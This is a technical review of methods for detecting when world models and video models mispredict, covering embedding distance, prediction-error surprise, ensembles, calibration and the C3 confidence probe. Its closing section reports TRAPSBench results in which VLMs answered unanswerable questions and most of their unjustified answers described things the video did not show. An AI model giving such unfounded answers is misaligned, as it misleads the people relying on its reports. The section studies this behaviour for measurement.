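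Suppose changing an action by d moves the true outcome by at least m·d and the predicted outcome by at most L·d, with L smaller than m. If the original prediction was exact, the new error is at least (m − L)·d. The prediction's nearest-neighbour distance rises by at most L·d, because it cannot rise by more than the prediction moves. With m = 1, L = 0.1 and d = 2, the error is at least 1.8, but the nearest-neighbour distance rises by at most 0.2.

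Yu and colleagues trained the model to respond more strongly to its controls, then used nearest-neighbour distance to reject unsafe steering commands from a random driver. The share of safe runs rose from 60% to 80% in simulation, but only from 24% to 38% on a real robot. They suggest that embedding distance works poorly under real-world visual variation, which no reference set can cover fully. A learned density model, which estimates how probable an embedding is, did much better on the same robot, where the share of safe runs rose from 90% to 100%. Each real-robot figure comes from 50 runs.

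### Where in the network to measure

A network computes many embeddings on the way to its output, and whether distance predicts failure can depend on which embedding is used. In *ATLAS*, Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) measured the mean distance to the 50 nearest of 1,500 training frames at several points in LeWM. They then tested how well this distance predicted which of 200 attempts at a task would fail. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into position, moving between two rooms and moving a cube. For comparison, they computed the distance using the true positions in the simulator. All figures are AUROCs.

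| Task | LeWM's image features | LeWM's planning embedding | True positions | Planning embedding after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Two rooms | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Cube | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Distance in the planning embedding, where LeWM predicts and compares states, was little better than guessing at identifying unusual states. LeWM's training pushes these embeddings towards a standard bell-shaped distribution to prevent the network from giving every image the same embedding. Fang and colleagues think this also removes much of the information about which states are unusual. They retrained the model so that images far apart in the earlier features stayed far apart in the planning embedding, which restored most of the signal.

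These figures are more encouraging than those of Tian and colleagues, partly because Fang and colleagues measured frames that the robot had actually reached. They also averaged the distance over the last three steps of each attempt. By then a failing robot may already be in a strange position, so the results do not show how early the signal would warn of failure.

### The case against feature distance

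Li and colleagues argue that these problems go deeper than a poor choice of layer. Their paper is about image classifiers that have seen only familiar classes. The part of it that concerns feature distance runs roughly as follows:

1. Feature distance measures whether a network's embedding of an input is unusual. Whether the input comes from a different distribution is another question.
2. A network learns features that help with its training task. It has no reason to learn the ones that would set new inputs apart, so new and familiar inputs may get overlapping embeddings. Where they do, no distance can separate them.
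3. Even if some features do separate them, which ones these are depends on the new inputs, and the developer hasn't seen those. The other features add noise to the distance.
4. A detector built from familiar data alone therefore cannot be relied on to recognise new inputs.

Li and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of familiar and new pictures overlap, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of pictures from outside its classes. For each pairing of network and set, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both the familiar and the new pictures. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the new pictures, which a real detector doesn't have. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the new pictures from the familiar ones on the harder sets.

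They describe the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, as irreducible for any method based on those features. This is slightly overstated, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary, while a distance can pick out new inputs that surround a familiar cluster on all sides. The oracle's AUROC is a good estimate of the best achievable score, but not a strict limit.

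In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to tell dogs from cats during training, and its embeddings of the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

To test the premise about irrelevant features, they found the directions in which the embeddings of both groups varied most and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, so the discarded directions had been lowering it by at least that much. But choosing the directions required the new pictures, and for one network the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on the other two. The two-number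 embedding has the same weakness, because its Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to changes in lighting, which is a mistake if lighting causes a particular model to fail.

The same two problems occur when a network predicts physical quantities. *MOOD* (2026) tested 15 detectors on models that predict properties of materials. In some tasks, a classifier trained on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples found a signal in the embeddings that the detectors mostly missed. In others, neither the classifier nor the detectors found a signal. However, the detectors' AUROC tended to be higher where the shift reduced prediction accuracy more.

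### Richer features and other replies

The best reply to Li and colleagues is to use a network trained on much more varied data. Such training pushes the network to learn many distinctions, including the one between cats and dogs, so fewer new inputs should overlap with familiar ones. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally helps. They also point out that detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, but that one of the sets of "new" pictures came from that version. Those networks had probably already been trained on similar pictures.

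They also tested twelve networks of increasing size to see whether scale solves the problem. On the hardest set, the largest version of DINOv2 still had an irreducible error of more than 5%, which shrank very slowly with scale. The best of six detection methods also remained well below the oracle. Selecting the relevant directions closed much of that gap, so the larger networks contained useful information that the detectors did not use. Scale helps with overlapping embeddings, but a developer still has to choose a distance measure without knowing what will change.

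Better distance measures can recover some of this information. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales embeddings to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance, which consistently improved detection across three pretrained networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted one of the network's own training classes as unfamiliar. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The benchmarks used by Li and colleagues did not have this flaw.

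Their argument also matters less if the aim is to catch failures, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend. A world model that embeds a dog like a cat may still correctly predict how the dog jumps off a sofa, in which case failing to flag the dog as unfamiliar does no harm. Overlap is dangerous when the network gives similar embeddings to things that move differently.

### Reference data when the training data is secret

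Users who don't have access to a model's training data need a substitute. The most useful one is probably a collection of scenes for which they have checked the model's predictions and found them right. A new scene that is far from all of these is unlike anything they have verified, which is a reason for caution whatever the model was trained on. If the collection is small, though, many scenes that the model would predict correctly will also look unfamiliar.

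Public datasets are another option, but they may differ from the secret data in unknown ways. As one check, Lin and colleagues, who used other models to choose unusual objects for their benchmark, compared those objects with the training data of open-source VLMs and found negligible overlap in meaning. This supports their choice of objects for those VLMs but doesn't show whether the objects are also unusual for closed ones.

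Users cannot access the embeddings of many closed models. They can embed the scenes with an open network such as DINOv2 instead, but the distance then depends on which differences between scenes DINOv2's embeddings capture. These may not be the differences that cause the closed model to fail.

When a system combines parts trained on different data, the reference set should match the part whose predictions are in doubt. DINOv2 was trained on roughly 142 million images, but the world model that Jing and Boularias built on top of it learned about cloth from 100 short sequences. A cloth folded in a new way could resemble images DINOv2 was trained on and still be unlike anything the world model has learned to predict, so Jing and Boularias trained their novelty detector on the small set.

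VLMs raise a further difficulty because their input includes a question. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering*, by Shi and Lee, compares Mahalanobis distances for the image, the question and the two together with other kinds of score. All the tested methods had trouble with new combinations of familiar images and familiar questions, and with small changes in the type of image. For example, photographs of kitchens and questions about whether something will float may each be common in the reference data, even if the two never appear together.

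### The two bouncing balls

We can apply the two-number embedding to the superball (case A) and the strangely lit ordinary ball (case B). Suppose the average rebound in the reference data is 2.5 diameters, and a detector embeds the model's predicted clip. The threshold is a Mahalanobis distance of 3.

In case A, the ball looks ordinary and the model predicts a rebound of 2.5 diameters. Neither number deviates from the mean, so the distance is 0 and the detector misses the failure. The model's prediction does not change with the ball's real bounciness, much as the world model of Yu and colleagues barely responded to steering. In case B, the predicted rebound is also 2.5, but the lighting deviates by 8, so the distance is √(64/4) = 4 and the detector raises a false alarm.

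Once the superball has bounced, the detector can embed the recorded clip instead. The rebound of about 9.0 diameters is 6.5 above the mean, so the distance is √(6.5²/0.25) = 13. That alarm comes too late for a robot trying to catch the ball on its first bounce.

A developer could prevent the false alarm by giving lighting less weight, but this is safe only if lighting does not affect the model's predictions, and it often does affect planning. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that planning success dropped sharply for most of the world models tested after even mild changes to the scene. It is safer to test the model under unusual lighting and add the clips it predicts correctly to the reference set. Clips of superballs should be left out until the model predicts them correctly, because otherwise the detector would classify even the recorded 9-diameter bounce as familiar.

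## Prediction error as a measure of surprise

Prediction error, or surprise, measures the difference between what a world model predicts and what a camera then records. Unlike distance from reference data, it depends on whether the prediction came true. But it is usually available only after the event, and it can be large for reasons unrelated to physics.

### From infants to paired videos

Infants can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method, which compares how long infants look at an ordinary event and at an impossible one. If they look longer when a toy vanishes behind a screen, they probably expected it to persist. Infants under one year old reliably show knowledge of hidden objects and continuous motion, as Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) recount in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*.

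The machine version replaces looking time with prediction error. A model processes a matched pair of videos, one possible and one impossible, and gets the pair right if its error is higher on the impossible one. Random guessing scores 50%. Matching is important because some scenes are harder to predict than others, even when nothing in them violates physical law. Leaves blowing in the wind, for example, raise the error in both videos of a pair, so the difference between the two errors still reflects the impossible event. A detector used on a real scene has no matching video for comparison, so it must rely on a threshold.

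### How to compute the score

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the score as

S(x, a) = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x))

Here x is the video and a is the robot's action, if there is one. The function f_C turns the context, usually the earlier frames, into embeddings. The predictor p uses these and the action to predict the embeddings of the target, usually the later frames. The function f_T computes the target's actual embeddings, and d measures the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings, for example as the mean absolute difference.

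A long video needs many overlapping windows, and a detector's result depends on how it combines their scores. Suppose a clip has 20 windows, of which 19 have an error of 0.40 and one, containing the impossible event, has an error of 0.60. The maximum is 0.60, but the average is only 0.41, and ordinary differences between clips could easily hide an increase of 0.01. Su and colleagues plotted the error over time for a few pairs of possible and impossible videos and found that the curves were very similar. They concluded that classification by average error is highly sensitive to noise.

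Many video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from video and do not forecast later frames from earlier ones. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, therefore use a different score. They add known noise ε to a video x, have the model estimate the noise, and measure the squared error:

L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here x_t is the video with noise level t, and ε_θ is the model's estimate. A lower loss is an approximate proxy for a higher likelihood under the model, because the loss only bounds the likelihood. The model's error rate is the share of pairs in which the possible video does not get the lower loss.

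Yuan and colleagues rendered pairs of possible and impossible videos for 12 scenarios, including dropped balls, waving cloth and moving shadows. The average error rates of 12 generators, all now old, ranged from 43.6% to 60.8%. On waving cloth, eight of the 12 had error rates above 75%, too high to be explained by guessing, so they systematically gave the impossible cloth the lower loss. The researchers suggest that some impossible events are visually simpler and so easier to model. The method also requires access to a model's noise estimates, which outsiders don't have for closed generators.

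### Observed futures and generated videos

If the prediction is compared with footage of what really happened, the error score comes too late to prevent the error. But a robot that mispredicts one bounce can still stop relying on the model before the next, and a developer can collect the worst errors for retraining. If the error is measured in the quantity that matters, such as rebound height, it can also be used as the label for testing other signals.

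To get a warning in advance, a developer can use one model to score a video that another has generated. The scoring model treats the first part of the video as context and the rest as the target. The score measures how well the two models agree, so this works only if they have different weaknesses.

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *GEOPHYS*. The video generator MAGI-1 continued each real clip in 16 different ways, and they used V-JEPA 2's prediction error to choose one. Selection raised the score for how closely the motion matched real footage from 50.0% to 62.3%, where 100% means as close as a second take of the same event. Always choosing the best candidate would have given 72.9%. The error is therefore useful for ranking candidates. However, an index of how much motion the clips contained fell from 0.096 to 0.040, compared with 0.066 for the best candidates.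 The ranking may partly favour calm videos, which would be a problem when the right prediction is a fall or a spill.

### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of surprise. Its 1,416 computer-rendered videos cover four principles: objects persist when hidden, keep their shape and structure, move continuously, and do not pass through one another.

Each scene has four videos. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way. In the two possible videos, the ball hits the brick and changes course, or rolls straight on when there is no brick. The two impossible videos swap these motions, so the ball rolls straight through the brick or changes course with nothing in its way. A model that always has a lower error for straight rolling therefore gets the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong.

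The table gives accuracy in 2025 for people and for four models scored by prediction error. The original IntPhys is an earlier test with simpler scenes.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

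V-JEPA was nearly perfect on the simple scenes and near chance on the realistic ones. The models' main-set scores are also generous, because Bordes and colleagues report the best of several settings. The human participants had a harder task because they judged each video on its own.

More training video does not seem to help much. Su and colleagues measured 52% for a version of V-JEPA 2 trained on over 1.7 million hours of video and 54% for a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports similar scores on GRASP, another test with paired videos. The original V-JEPA scored 50.7%, further training on video raised this to 55.6%, and adding physical measurements over time raised it to 57.8%.

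The highest scores on IntPhys 2 come from GEOPHYS, which does not use a world model. It runs each frame through an image network and measures how smoothly the embedding changes from frame to frame, on the theory that impossible events cause jerks and sharp turns. Internò and colleagues report scores between 58.8% and 61.7% for four networks used individually, 77.5% for a majority vote, and 93.3% for a rule that uses the most confident network's answer.

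The two combined figures need caution. Four independent networks that are each right 60% of the time would reach only about 65% by majority vote, with ties broken at random. At least one of the four would be right on 97% of pairs, but scoring 93.3% would require confidence to be an extremely good guide to which network is right. The paper's breakdown by difficulty also conflicts with its headline results. The majority vote scores 69% to 70% at every level, which cannot average 77.5%, and the best single network scores 50% to 53%, which cannot average 61.7%. About 60% is therefore a safer estimate for a single network, and the combined results need replication.

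### Teleported objects and outdoor footage

Surprise looks more promising when the violation is blatant. LeWorldModel (LeWM) is the small world model used in two of the tests of embedding distance. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, recorded its prediction error in three simulated environments, where an object suddenly jumped to a random place in some runs and changed colour in others. The jump caused a clear spike in all three environments, while the colour change caused a smaller, statistically non-significant rise.

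Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, trained a similar model on about 31,000 frames from a farm robot. During training, an extra loss term pushed the embedding of each camera image towards the embedding of a matching depth map, which records how far away things are. This was meant to make the embeddings reflect the scene's layout more than its colours. Once trained, the model needs only camera images.

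The test clips contained jumps in position or brightness, reversed motion, or swapped colours. "Separation" is the average error on these clips minus the average error on normal ones. On TartanGround, a collection of simulated scenes with a different robot, the depth training increased separation from 0.035 to 0.099, but accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. On new footage from the farm robot, separation rose from 0.067 to 0.120, but accuracy stayed at 78.7%.

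A model can have a larger separation without being a better detector. If all its errors tripled, its separation would triple too, but the ranking of the clips would not change. Khan argues that separation is more informative than accuracy because accuracy levels off on easy violations, but accuracy here was well below 100%. The depth-trained model also had extra capacity during training, and no experiment separates the effect of that capacity from the effect of depth training.

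The two tests also treat colour differently. Maes and colleagues consider a weak response to a sudden colour change a good sign because the change is only visual, while Khan counts such a change as a violation that the model should detect. Either choice is defensible, since real objects rarely change colour abruptly, but a high score means different things in the two tests.

### The same motion, lawful and impossible

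Hristov and colleagues tested whether prediction error depends on physical lawfulness or only on the kind of motion. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap in the platform. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | lawful | impossible |
| Gap | impossible | lawful |

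They created 256 versions with different sphere sizes, starting positions, cameras and colours. Each version came in its original colours, with a 30-degree hue shift throughout, and with the same shift starting partway through, for 3,072 clips in all. The largest V-JEPA 2 model they tested received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the embeddings of the rest.

Stopping had a higher average error than falling in both settings, by 0.0067 over the platform and 0.0069 over the gap, so the platform made almost no difference. If error measured lawfulness, stopping would have had the higher error only over the gap. In each setting, the two clips began with the same frames, so the model made the same prediction for both. On average, that prediction was closer to falling, even when a solid platform was in the way. Continued motion may be easier to extrapolate than a sudden stop, but the experiment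 does not test this explanation.

The researchers then chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on 24 separate versions and applied it unchanged to the 256. The table shows the results for clips with the original colours.

| Setting | Lawful clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 46% | 27.1% | 0.08 |
| Gap | 38% | 1% | 80.7% | 0.88 |
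| Both | 69% | 23% | 53.9% | 0.50 |

Someone who tested only the gap would have concluded that the detector worked well. Reversing the score would fix the platform results but make the detector fail on the gap.

The result undermines prediction error as a way to detect impossible events more than as a way to detect a model's own failures. When the sphere stops on the platform but the model's prediction is closer to a sphere falling through it, a high error may correctly flag a bad prediction. It is a false alarm only if the detector is supposed to flag violations of physical laws. To count how many alarms correctly flagged bad predictions, researchers would need to convert the predicted embeddings into positions and set a tolerance for position error.

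### Still frames, changed colours and wrong actions

Some prediction error has little to do with events in the video, so a high error does not show that anything happened. Hristov and colleagues divided 192 simulated videos of collisions, falling dominoes and objects in water into windows of 16 frames. They then made a frozen version of each window by replacing all its frames with copies of a single one. A smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error on the frozen windows than on the originals. In the average video, about 84% of the original windows had an error no higher than that of their frozen versions.

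This control has a weakness, because a ball frozen in mid-air is physically odd and perhaps should raise the error. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in an earlier pilot, six of the ten videos contained a window that was already almost still but had a high error, and freezing those windows raised the error further.

Shifting the hue of a whole window had the opposite effect and lowered the average error by 0.003, about a ninth of the effect of freezing. Darkening the whole window lowered it by a similar amount. Neither change affects the motion. These tests used a version of the score in which the model processes the whole window before the target frames are hidden, so information about the target can leak into the prediction. The results may not apply to a forecast made from earlier frames alone.

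The error does respond to relevant information. When the researchers kept the observed outcome the same but gave the model the opposite of the action that had caused it, the error rose in LeWorldModel and in two models built on DINOv2. But recolouring could raise the error more. In one comparison, where the two changes altered the pixels by about the same amount, a new hue raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050 and a wrong action raised it by 0.003.

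These results also weaken the reassurance from Maes and colleagues' colour test. The rise in error in that test was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that colour has no effect. In 256 new episodes in one of the same environments, LeWorldModel's error clearly depended on colour. In 233 of them, the error was higher when a block was suddenly recoloured to match the robot's blue marker than when it was recoloured orange.

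### Why a model's information may not appear in its error

A model can contain information about whether an event is possible even if its prediction error is no higher for impossible events. Hristov and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2. It was right about 58% of the time on new scenes using V-JEPA 2's embeddings, and 50% using simple pixel statistics. This modest advantage was too small to be certain on clips with unaltered colours. A similar classifier was about 98% accurate at identifying which of four colour and brightness treatments a clip had received.

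One reason for the gap is that averaging dilutes the physical difference. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers, and one of them differs by 0.5 between a possible and an impossible event. A classifier can give that number all the weight, but the prediction error averages over all 1,000, so the difference adds at most 0.0005. If lighting and texture change the average by 0.005 from clip to clip, they hide the physical difference.

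Another reason is that the classifier and the predictor have different tasks. The classifier receives the embedding of the whole event, including the outcome, and only has to detect that something is wrong. The predictor has to predict the physically lawful outcome before it happens. A network may detect that a sphere has passed through a platform and still fail to account for the platform when it predicts the sphere's path.

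How much information researchers find also depends on their method. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 scored 41% on IntPhys 2 with a linear classifier and 78% with one that could compare moments in time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports scores between roughly 55% and 68% for a range of video models, including generators. The choice of layer can matter too. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), a surprise test on the original IntPhys worked better with embeddings from the middle of V-JEPA 2's encoder than with those from its final layers. The paper suggests that the final layers are specialised for the training task and may not preserve details about individual objects.

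A developer with labelled examples could therefore train a classifier on the embeddings instead of using the raw error. This loses the main advantage of surprise, that it needs no labels, and the classifier may fail on kinds of violation that the examples do not cover.

### Six checks before calling error "surprise"

Hristov and colleagues propose six checks for anyone who wants to interpret prediction error as physical surprise.

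| Check | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Readout | Whether a linear classifier can tell possible from impossible events in new scenes |
| Geometry | How far, and in which directions, changes of appearance and of physics move the embeddings |
| Action | The error with correct and incorrect actions for the same observed outcome |
| Appearance and stillness | The error before and after recolouring a clip or repeating one frame |
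| Physical validity | The error on possible and impossible events, separately for each kind of motion and appearance |
| Calibration | False alarms and misses when a threshold set on some scenes is applied unchanged to others |

The last two checks matter most for a detector, because the first two concern what the embeddings contain and cannot show that the error is a good detector. In V-JEPA 2, for example, a change of hue moved the first-layer embedding by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos and the last-layer embedding by only 8%, which suggests that the embeddings become less sensitive to colour in later layers. But when the researchers used such distances to predict how the error would change in the sphere experiment, the distances added almost nothing to what the experimental conditions and simple image statistics already explained.

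The researchers acknowledge several limits. The sphere experiment covers one kind of simulated event with few cameras, colours and lighting conditions, and they did not test real footage. They also analysed the readout on IntPhys 2 after seeing earlier results. The videos used for the still-frame test have no labels for physical violations, so that test cannot measure accuracy. They do not claim that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge or that prediction error is useless for planning or finding anomalies. More varied training might make a model's error less sensitive to appearance.

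### Surprise and the two balls

For the superball (case A), there is no prediction error to measure until the ball has bounced. The error is then 6.5 diameters, and the alarm is correct even though the bounce breaks no physical law. The alarm comes too late for the first catch, but it can warn a robot about the second. The ball will next rise to about 8.1 diameters, while a model that still assumes a restitution of 0.5 will predict about 2.3.

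For the ordinary ball in strange light (case B), the prediction is right, so the error in height is zero and there is no false alarm. The lighting may still change an error measured in embeddings, and it is hard to predict whether that error will rise or fall. In the sphere experiment, a constant shift in hue slightly reduced the share of lawful clips flagged, from 69% to 65%. Other models or stranger lighting could increase the error, so the developer needs to include clips with unusual lighting when setting the threshold.

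Scoring a generated video in advance does not solve case A. Suppose a generator shows the superball rebounding to 2.5 diameters, and the scoring model has also learned mainly from ordinary balls. The wrong video will then have a low prediction error, and the detector will miss the failure. The same detector would be more likely to raise an alarm if a better generator correctly showed a rebound of 9 diameters.

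## The model's own uncertainty

If a model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, its uncertainty can also warn of failure before the outcome occurs. Unlike prediction error, uncertainty can be measured without a recording of the outcome.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Nobody can tell from a photograph of a tossed die which face will land upward. The result depends on details of the throw that the picture doesn't show, so more training data would not help a model predict it. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, from *alea*, the Latin word for a die.

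Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) gives the example of a video generator trained only on cats and dogs and asked for a roaring lion. One run might show a large cat meowing in a park, and another a cat barking in a forest. Training on videos of lions would reduce this uncertainty.

Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. A good model should be unsure how a die will land even though dice are familiar objects, so a detector that responded to all uncertainty would treat every die as unfamiliar. If the aim is to catch failures, both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matter, because a prediction that the die will show a four is wrong five times in six.

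### Disagreement among separately trained models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones because training does not determine their answers there.

Suppose a ball rolls towards a fork, and each of M models gives a probability p_m that it will go left. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

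H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + D

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models, which estimates chance. D measures their disagreement, which estimates lack of knowledge. In this invented example, the average prediction is 50–50 in both scenes:

| Scene | Four models' probabilities of "left" | Total uncertainty | Chance | Disagreement (D) |
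|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, symmetrical fork | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unfamiliar fork | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Video models often have billions of parameters, so few developers can afford to train several for an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one model, which it runs repeatedly with a different random set of weights set to zero each time. Both methods miss errors that all the models or runs share. The small generators tested by Kang and colleagues tended to copy familiar examples, and if every member of an ensemble copies the same one, they will all give the same wrong answer.

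### Disagreement among repeated samples

Video generators start from random noise, so a single generator can produce many versions of the same scene, even if its internals are secret.

Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar built a method called S-QUBED on this idea. A language model first expands a caption ℓ into ten more detailed captions, and the generator then makes ten videos from each, 100 in all. The method embeds the captions and videos and estimates the entropy h of each group from how widely its embeddings scatter:

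h(V | ℓ) = h(V | Z) + h(Z | ℓ)

V is the video and Z is the detailed caption. The last term measures how vague the original caption was, and the researchers treat it as aleatoric uncertainty. They treat h(V | Z), the variation that remains once the caption is detailed, as epistemic. In tests with the generator Cosmos-Predict2, total uncertainty was higher when the generated videos were less accurate. But the split is questionable for physical prediction. Even a very detailed caption doesn't determine how a die will land, so h(V | Z) includes physical chance as well as lack of knowledge.

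Agreement among samples can be misleading too. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) gave six video generators the starting picture for each of nine scenes whose outcomes have known odds, and had each generator make 32 videos per scene. In Veo 3.1's videos, a tossed die landed on the same face all 32 times, and a person reaching a T-junction always turned the same way. Of the 44 combinations of generator and scene with enough usable videos to test, 28 differed significantly from the true odds. The other 16 may also have been off, because 32 videos can reveal only large differences.

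Most of the generators produced too few of the possible outcomes. Variation also depends on guidance, a setting that controls how closely a generator follows its prompt. In the one model where Sadeghi and colleagues could change it, weaker guidance gave more varied outcomes but fewer usable videos. A developer therefore can't conclude from 32 matching videos that the generator's prediction is well founded.

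Researchers have adapted disagreement in other ways, such as comparing one long prediction with two short ones or measuring the spread of a robot's proposed actions (action entropy).

### What calibration means

Instead of inferring uncertainty from disagreement, a developer can train a model to output a confidence. Such a confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the predictions with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. Here are 100 invented predictions:

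| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. The result is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

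A model's confidence can have a low ECE and still be useless for detecting failures. If a model gets 74 of 100 predictions correct and assigns each one a confidence of 0.74, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the confidence does not distinguish failures from successes.

### C3, a confidence for each patch of a video

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model to produce a confidence for each small part of its output. The model receives a camera image and a robot's planned actions, and generates a video of the result. The method, called C3, has five steps:

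1. The video model generates the video in compressed form, with several numbers for each small patch of the picture.
2. A probe, which is a small extra network, reads the model's internal features from its second-to-last layer, together with the actions.
3. For each number x̂ in the compressed video, the probe outputs a confidence q̂ between 0 and 1 that x̂ is within a tolerance ε of the true value x*.
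4. During training, the true video supplies the label y, which is 1 if |x̂ − x*| ≤ ε and 0 otherwise. The probe learns by minimising the Brier score, the average of (q̂ − y)².
5. The method turns the confidences into a heatmap over the video, with red for low confidence.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, rewards probabilities that match how often the outcome occurs. Suppose 70% of patches of a certain kind are within the tolerance. A probe that always outputs 0.7 for them has an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one that always outputs 1 scores 0.30. An output of 0.7 gives the lowest average score of any constant output.

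The researchers built one version with a fixed tolerance, one that accepts any tolerance as an input, and one that sorts errors into bands. They trained all three on Bridge, a collection of recordings of a real robot arm in 24 environments, and tested them on 110 other Bridge recordings. All three were well calibrated, and the fixed-tolerance version was the best.

The confidences were less good at identifying the errors. Their correlation with the size of the error, ideally close to −1, was −0.37 for the fixed tolerance and −0.17 for the adjustable one. For the version with bands, the correlation was positive until the researchers excluded the largest errors, which changed it to −0.13. In a separate comparison, the variance among repeated generations correlated slightly more strongly with error (0.42) than C3 did (−0.36). The signs differ because variance measures uncertainty and C3 measures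 confidence. However, C3 needs only one generation.

### Fifty trajectories on a real robot

Mei and colleagues also tested C3 on a real robot in a toy kitchen, in conditions unlike those in Bridge. They recorded ten trajectories in each of five settings: unfamiliar background objects, changed lighting, extra clutter, new or rearranged target objects, and a gripper with an object such as a towel or soft toy attached. The ECE over all 50 trajectories was 0.10. In the examples they show, the heatmaps marked areas where errors were plausible. Under extreme lighting, for instance, the model shifted the scene's colours towards those in its training data, and C3 gave the recoloured areas low confidence.

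This is encouraging evidence that calibration can hold when the scene changes, but it doesn't show how well C3 would flag failures. Mei and colleagues report no AUROC, detection rate or false-alarm rate for the test, and with only ten trajectories per setting, any such estimate would be imprecise. A detector that caught ten failures out of ten could still have a true detection rate as low as 69% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Each video contains many patches, but these tend to succeed or fail together, so they add much less information than the same number of separate scenes.

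The test also mainly covers changes in appearance. The researchers chose lightweight attachments for the gripper so that the robot's motion would barely change, and no setting deliberately changed friction, weight or bounciness. The test therefore includes scenes like case B, the ordinary ball in strange light, but none designed to be like case A, the superball.

### VLMs that answer without enough evidence

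A VLM can express uncertainty by declining to answer. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested this with 1,404 pairs about simulated physics, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question. In 500 of the pairs, the unanswerable version is a video that stops before the outcome is settled, for example while dice are still tumbling. The table shows how often five of the 16 VLMs declined to answer when shown these shortened videos. Their instructions were to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

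| Model | Declined, no instruction | Declined, with instruction | Wrongly declined on full videos, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.7% | 80.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9% | 91.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.4% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct (235B) | 11.6% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.2% | 7.8% | 0.6% |

These models are no longer the latest, but adding one sentence had a striking effect. Pramono and colleagues also sorted about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models and found that 87% to 99% described things the video did not show.

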